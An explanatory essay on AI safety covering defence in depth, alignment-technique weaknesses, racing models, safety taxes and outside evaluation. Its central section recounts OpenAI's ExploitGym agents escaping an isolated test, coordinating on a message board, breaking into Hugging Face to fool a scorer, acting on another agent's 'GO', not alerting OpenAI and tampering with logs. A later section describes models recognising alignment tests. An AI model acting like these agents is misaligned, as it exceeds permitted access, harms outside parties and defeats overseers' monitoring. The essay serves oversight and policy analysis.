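Hardly anybody expects one safeguard to be reliable enough on its own. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A nuclear power station needs reliable equipment, but it also has surveillance systems and emergency plans in case the equipment fails. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind uses the idea in its plans against misuse. Defence in depth gives less protection if the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

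### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against fraudulent payments by its office agent: the agent's training, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer. Each misses 10% of bad payments. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses a tenth of the bad payments that get past the training, and the reviewer misses a tenth of those that get past the monitor. Together, the three safeguards miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad payments.

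Suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause defeats all three safeguards. Perhaps the agent, the monitor and the reviewer all check payments against the same supplier list, and a thief has altered it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each safeguard still misses 10% of cases overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. Together, the three then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. That is about fifty times the earlier combined rate, yet testing the safeguards one at a time would show a 10% miss rate for each in both situations.

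A fourth safeguard that relies on the same list hardly helps, however accurate it is otherwise. A phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on the list, so even if it catches only half of the bad payments, it would cut the total to about 2.5%. A mediocre safeguard can therefore help more than an excellent one if its weaknesses differ from those of the safeguards already in place.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

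Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment research. They chose seven techniques and asked how each would cope with seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

- Developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
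- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

They answered by argument, not experiment. The last column of the table lists the conditions that each technique clearly avoids according to their summary.

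| Technique | Idea | Clearly avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outperform its supervisor | Cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner | Early deception |
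| Representation engineering | Engineers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Cost, capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult checking |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Early deception, emergent misalignment, difficult checking, dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | Everything except cost and dangerous generalisation |

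The three cheap techniques in the top rows share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three has closer to one safeguard than three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering doesn't require people to judge difficult answers. But both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate.

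The table lists conditions without probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. Two techniques might both struggle with deceptive models but miss different ones. Some of the entries are also unreliable. For instance, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary, but say in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis highly exploratory. The result for the three cheap techniques is the most convincing, because they all rely on similar training processes and on somebody being able to judge the model's answers.

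Dung and Mai left out monitoring, evaluations and the institutions around a model. They consider them promising additions to a defence in depth because these measures work so differently from training.

### Societal safeguards share causes too

Safeguards that work very differently can still fail together. For example, if a company's internal safety committee, an outside auditor and a government agency all rely on the same test results from the developer, one mistake in those results can get past all three.

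Incentives can have the same effect. A launch date that leaves engineers no time to fix the cause of a bad score also gives testers less time to notice the score and makes managers less willing to hear about it. The same pressure affects which technical safeguards a company funds. Dung and Mai judge that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. They doubt that private companies will pay for these methods and suggest publicly funded projects.

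It also matters who picks the auditor. Suppose nine out of ten auditors would object to a particular fault. If an agency assigns an auditor at random, the chance of missing the fault is 10%. If the company knows the auditors' habits and wants to hide the fault, it can hire the one who wouldn't object, and the chance rises to nearly 100%. The auditors are equally good in both cases, but when the company chooses, its wishes influence which faults the audit misses.

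### What happened between May and July 2026

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, tested several of these safeguards. The company was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave agents 898 tasks, called ExploitGym, in an environment without direct internet access, and meant them to work separately. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

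The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
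| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
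| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They obtained some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

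Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Almost everyone assumed at first that they were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They believed the scorer would reject an answer if the agent hadn't solved the task properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

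Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The agents were no more independent than the three alignment techniques, because nearly all were copies of one model and a flaw in its training could affect hundreds of them at once.

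### Which safeguards were missing, and why

OpenAI's public products use automatic filters called classifiers to block dangerous hacking. OpenAI switched these off for ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do. Testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task, so this was a reasonable choice for a hacking test, provided that something else kept the agents contained.

Several other safeguards were missing. The agents ran without the instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that these evaluations ran without monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI had used those monitors mainly on its internal coding agents and many of its training runs.

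The need to measure capability doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only reads the reasoning and alerts a person doesn't stop the model from doing its best. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what kinds of behaviour to look for.

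The missing safeguards seem to have a common cause. OpenAI treated a test in an isolated environment as needing less protection than a product. It therefore relied mainly on the isolation, and when that failed, the safeguards that might have caught the agents weren't there. In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI says that security controls must be independent of one another.

The same belief would help explain the decision on 27 June. The security tool had worked, and staff had correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was going well. This is a guess, since OpenAI has published the advice but not the reasoning behind it.

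Information also failed to reach the people who needed it inside the company. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff identified one again in June. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the board existed or how significant the messages were. They repaired the service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

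OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much blame the delayed response deserves. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter public account says they "should have".

In June, the run could continue unless somebody had a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed this for the most severe alerts, and staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

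### Six days on site

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling misaligned AI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the arrangement.

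OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days on site. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI chose the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from what they published. They agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and collaborated, and whether they tried to conceal what they did.

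The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. So the outside researchers explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but they couldn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI.

The records were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had made a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to check, it replied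 that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

The second check helped little because it had the same bias as the first. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that Sol lied to them, although they found no case of it. The agents had also tampered with parts of about 7% of the records. All the tampering the researchers found was small and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

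Many people praised OpenAI's openness. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thank the company for sharing over a thousand unredacted records. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail. Greenblatt said the team's understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly on the last visit, when it received much fuller records.

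Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders, but object that the company with the most at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter account quotes the agents at some length but not the staff, whose reasoning would be more useful for understanding what happened in June.

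Taking no fee doesn't make an investigator fully independent either. METR needs companies to keep inviting it in. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other developers from sharing information, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on future invitations has a similar reason to be gentle with the companies it investigates.

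Official investigators don't need an invitation, and they can ask about the decisions that OpenAI's agreement with the researchers left out. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are also investigating.

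### Which task failed?

Training was the first safeguard to fail. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. Training also had not adequately taught the agents that they could stop when a task was impossible. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

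Monitoring partly worked. Security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the breach. People misjudged the danger after the first alert. Escalation failed after the second, when what colleagues already knew didn't reach the people in charge. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls the monitoring inadequate, which is fair for the week when OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked another company.

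There was hardly any outside oversight, so it could not have prevented the breach. The law has a gap around internal testing, and the victim was the first outsider to discover the attack.

Better judgement and escalation look like the easiest ways OpenAI could have prevented this attack. Staff already had the alert, and pausing one evaluation takes little effort compared with rebuilding a research environment. But a pause wouldn't have fixed the model's tendency to cheat, which might have caused trouble in another test.

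People who put technical work first can point out that a model trained to report a broken task and stop wouldn't have needed such strong containment. They can also cite OpenAI's finding that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI already had these measures and didn't use them here, because it was testing a research model, not selling a product. That counts against the claim that people will adopt safety measures once doing so is easy.

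Supporters of pacing think OpenAI's models had become too capable for the company to supervise. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no developer has a robust solution and that he wanted more time to find one. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, because a similar jump in scale and ambition might lead agents to take over the company that runs them. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The evidence that haste caused the breach is weaker. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise, which looks hurried, but it says it had made repairs and had not understood the message board, and it does not mention a deadline.

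On the whole-system view, people's decisions matter more than the model. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count 64 days from the first warning to the last shutdown and argue that talk of rogue agents helps OpenAI defend itself. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, a fact that bears on its safety culture. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise told PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue is a distraction.

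Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say there is no evidence that people couldn't control these agents. The agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart, so the July repairs didn't control them. Shutting the models down did stop them, as far as anyone knows, which supports the narrower claim that OpenAI could have stopped them earlier.

The agents' own behaviour unexpectedly illustrates the view that alignment depends on who sets the goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation even though the other agent had no right to give it orders. Hugging Face was affected without ever having agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

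## Does competition cancel the gains from safety research?

Safeguards take time and money that a developer could spend on getting ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company can cut its safety spending to move faster and its rivals then cut theirs to keep up, leaving them all in much the same positions with less safety than any of them wanted. Economists and political scientists have turned this argument into formal models. Some of these models also support the claim that developers may respond to better safety technology by taking bigger risks, which could cancel the benefit of the research or even make a disaster more likely.

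### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

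A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

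The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team half as much as going from the worst capability to the best.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
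| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams does not increase the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Information about teams' capabilities is dangerous because it can reveal that the race is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking (low µ), it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only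 their own.

This is an argument against making developers reveal their progress only if each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. Hidden progress then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. AI developers make many decisions over several years, so this model is probably the better guide to transparency.

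Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, because teams gain less by skimping on safety. They recommend research into approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which is close to Christiano's case for a low alignment tax. However, they assume that every team can achieve complete safety by accepting a lower score. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, even a team with no rivals can't make it safe by going slowly.

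### When safer technology raises total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies improvements that make a dangerous technology less dangerous, rather than ones that make precautions cheaper. In its model, two rival states are developing a technology such as an autonomous weapon, and each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 that may rise over time. In every period, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

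Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, until the state reaches level 3 and the danger disappears. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose than have a disaster.

Research that makes the most powerful version of an AI system safer lowers the risk each time a state uses it. But it may also lead states to use that version when they would otherwise have chosen a weaker one. Researchers call this risk compensation and usually compare it to drivers going faster in safer cars.

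Stafford and colleagues prove that better safety technology can raise total risk when both states are at level 2, provided the weaker version has a middling chance of success and a low enough risk of disaster. While the risk of the most powerful version is above a certain threshold, the states can stick to the weaker version, so total risk stays the same however dangerous the powerful one is. Below the threshold, they use the powerful version, and total risk jumps. Better safety technology therefore raises total risk if it brings the powerful version's risk below the threshold, but not far enough below to make up for the jump.

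The next table shows this calculation for two tied states, using the same settings as the paper's charts. The weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it.

| Risk each time a state uses the most powerful version | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

When enmity is 0.3, the threshold is about 21%. Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 20% more than doubles the total, and researchers have to get it down to about 8% before the states are safer than when they started. When enmity is 0.6, the threshold is about 34%, so the states were already using the powerful version and the same research helps straight away. Reducing enmity never raises the total in this model, but it makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire.

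All three researchers also worked on a related model with others. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, companies in this model may take on so much extra risk to beat their rivals that a safety breakthrough does no good. A rise in total risk requires quite restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the race picks a winner, and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

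### A small example

Risk compensation can happen without a rival. In an illustrative model, a developer chooses a speed v to maximise v − L·k·v², where the first term is its gain from speed, k·v² is the chance of an accident, and L is the developer's own loss if one happens. The best speed is 1/(2Lk), because going any faster adds more expected loss than gain.

Let L be 2.5 and k be 0.2, then suppose that researchers halve k.

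| Situation | Speed | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1 | 20% | 0.5 |
| After the research | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| After the research, with a speed limit of 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.75 |

The developer is acting sensibly, because the research has doubled its payoff even though accidents are now twice as likely. But if each accident also causes a loss of 10 for everyone else, their expected loss rises from 2 to 4. With the speed limit, their expected loss falls to 1, and the developer still does better than before the research. Doubling L, the developer's own loss from an accident, would also help, for instance by making the developer pay for more of the damage. This cuts the risk of an accident to a quarter.

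The result depends on every extra unit of speed being worth as much as the last. If the gain is logarithmic, so that each doubling of speed is worth the same amount, the developer chooses a 20% risk whatever the value of k, and halving k only raises its speed by 41%. If the gain levels off faster than that, research lowers the risk. With a gain of 1 − 1/v, halving k raises the speed by 26% and the risk falls to about 16%.

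When people compete, the gain from taking more risk may not level off. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares stock-car racing with ordinary driving. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may be much more likely to win, while a commuter only gets to work a little sooner. Studies seem to find especially strong risk compensation among racing drivers.

A developer also can't compensate by speeding up if it is already going as fast as it can. In the example, if 1 were the highest speed anyone could reach, halving k would halve the risk even without a speed limit. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers didn't seem to be holding back. The essay's author mostly agreed about the present but expected developers to start holding back once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

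Developers used to release models as soon as they could, which made risk compensation much less likely. That has started to change. Anthropic, for instance, has paused general releases until its filters against misuse improve, so better filters should bring those releases forward. This is what risk compensation would look like, though it may well be a good trade.

Some safety researchers have worried for years that competition could cancel the gains from their work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on adjusting a model's internal representations, notes that the work might make people less concerned about deceptive AI and so encourage developers or countries to race harder. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until they have made a powerful technology much safer, or work on making a weaker version more attractive.

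### What safety costs current models

Competition gives developers little reason to skip safety measures that barely put them at a disadvantage. Researchers have measured some of the disadvantages, mostly for models that reason step by step before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained such a model to refuse harmful requests. One training dataset reduced its average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%, and another, which made the model safer than the first did, reduced it by 30.91%. By Christiano's standards, the larger drop is a serious handicap.

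Later methods do much better. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the drop in a model's score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. At each training step, they compare the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that points against reasoning. For example, if better reasoning lay to the east and the safety change went one step west and two steps north, they would keep only the two steps north. They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other methods, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

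Other safety measures have become cheaper too:

- In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers changed what a model learned about AI during pre-training. This improved its alignment but lowered average benchmark scores by 2–4 percentage points.
- Anthropic's first system of classifiers against misuse added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).
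- Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost of the replacement at about 1%. In Christiano's terms, efficiency went from about 81% to 99%.

The improved classifiers run a very cheap check on every exchange and call in a more powerful classifier only when something looks suspicious.

These results are good evidence that engineers can reduce a tax once they have measured it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring the tradeoff in conditions as close as possible to real use, then improving the performance of the safe design. But most of the measurements concern refusing harmful requests, not getting a very capable agent to pursue what people intend. They also leave out delay, which may be what sets a developer back most in a race. For example, a filter might add only 1% to computing costs, but its developer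 might have to hold a model back for two months to build it.

Developers can profit from some safety work. Customers notice when an office agent pays the wrong invoice or refuses a harmless request, so a developer can charge for fixing those faults. Anthropic's new classifiers saved computing power and annoyed fewer users, which gave the company commercial reasons to adopt them. Training on human feedback also made models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may have made developers comfortable releasing more capable models. The technique may therefore have been profitable and made each model safer, while also speeding up the race between developers.

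Customers are much less likely to pay for protection from rare disasters, which would mostly harm other people.

### How strongly do competitors push each other?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

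Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their opponents' moves mattered more. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

The experiment is better evidence for a race to the bottom than for risk compensation. People who hardly react to a higher risk are unlikely to speed up much when the risk falls. However, Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analysis of opponents and race position in advance, and the players risked only their own winnings. An AI company has more money at stake and more time to calculate.

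Among companies, the number of competitors may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough firms, all keep racing even though each expects a net loss from building the technology. A catastrophe would still hit a firm that dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

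Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If they still race but each must raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

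On these numbers, competition doesn't cancel the gains from safety research, but it removes much of the benefit that slower development could bring. The numbers aren't evidence that real companies behave this way, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that developers race as fast as the scenario assumes. In Gan's earlier model, cutting capabilities research had little benefit, but that model limited how much service customers could lose. The new model ignores what customers lose from a delay of more than four years.

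Safety research can also make restraint more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible development speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm passes it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced. If g is 0.5, staying at the threshold gives up half of that growth, so both firms prefer it to a joint race if racing carries a constant disaster risk of at least 10% a year. If g is 0.9, a 2% annual risk is enough. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do the same.

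### The race to the top

Amodei proposes that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, then uses the market to push others to adopt them. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the first company's published techniques, recruits and customers may favour a careful company, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom.

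Some formal work supports Amodei. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals match only part of a company's slowdown, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Whether competitors slow down at all depends on how the race divides the prize.

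Embedded evaluators are the best recent case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 and has since begun working with some. On 29 September, Anthropic and five other large companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates similar steps across the industry. This is quick for such an intrusive practice, but it is hard to attribute the speed to the market, because the government was involved and the Hugging Face breach had just given every developer a reason to look careful. The accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on the speed of AI development.

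Amodei's other evidence is mostly his own experience. He says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that other companies become interested in a practice once recruits mention it. But showing interest takes little effort, and racing companies would also copy practices that demand little of them or help them hire.

The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about burdensome practices that no law requires. If Amodei is right, competitors should adopt them and keep them even after falling behind. If the racing models are right, competitors should adopt the easy practices and drop the burdensome ones when a rival pulls ahead. Amodei's view would gain clear support if a leading company kept a long waiting period before using its new models for research, lost its lead and didn't shorten the wait. The evidence would be stronger if the new leader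 then adopted the same wait without government pressure.

Detecting risk compensation requires comparing how much safer a technique makes development at a given speed with how much developers speed up afterwards. In the small example, halving k lowers the total risk as long as speed rises by less than 41%. If risk instead grows in proportion to the number of equally capable models a company releases, halving the risk of each release lowers the total risk as long as releases less than double.

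## Can outsiders check what developers claim?

Finding out whether safety research is making AI development safer requires measuring how safe the models are, and developers hold most of the evidence. Regulators face the same difficulty. A government can forbid the release of dangerous models, but the ban works only as well as the test used to identify them. Engineers have to design that test, and it achieves little if the developer can choose who runs it and who sees the results.

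### Turning a rule into a measurement

A rule might forbid releasing a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. Somebody has to decide what counts as serious, and whether the help is for a novice or a trained biologist. A regulator might choose novices and forbid release if people with the model are at least twice as likely to complete certain laboratory tasks as people with only the internet. Nobody will let volunteers make a real weapon, so the testers pick harmless tasks that need similar skills. The rule then depends on how well those tasks represent the dangerous ones.

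The testers give 30 novices the model and 30 others only the internet. Nine people in the first group succeed and six in the second, so the success rate is 1.5 times as high with the model. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, so the model might lower a novice's chances or more than triple them. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 2.0, which is barely enough to show that the model stays below the threshold. Each test of that size would mean paying for 600 novices in a laboratory. The rule should also state in advance whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the developer.

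The testers also need a version of the model that won't refuse questions about pathogens, since a criminal might find a way around the refusals. Finally, the rule is binding only if somebody can stop the developer from releasing a model that tests above the threshold.

### What tests of a model can show

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions. The tasks can also be too easy to reveal the model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long frontier research projects, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

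By September, METR's own tests were the smaller part of its evaluation. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. For example, testers might give a model an impossible programming task and see whether it falsely reports success. These tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

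Evaluation awareness was already a problem in 2025. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception and found low rates, but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic later found that its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did, according to The Information.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It compares versions of the company's o3 model saved at different points in its capability training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model's written reasoning identified the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training had included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

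In one experiment, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain level would stop the company from deploying it. The model reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on. This reasoning did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that a *low* score would block deployment. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to depend on what the model stands to gain from it, and tests about something that matters to the model may be the most likely to trigger it.

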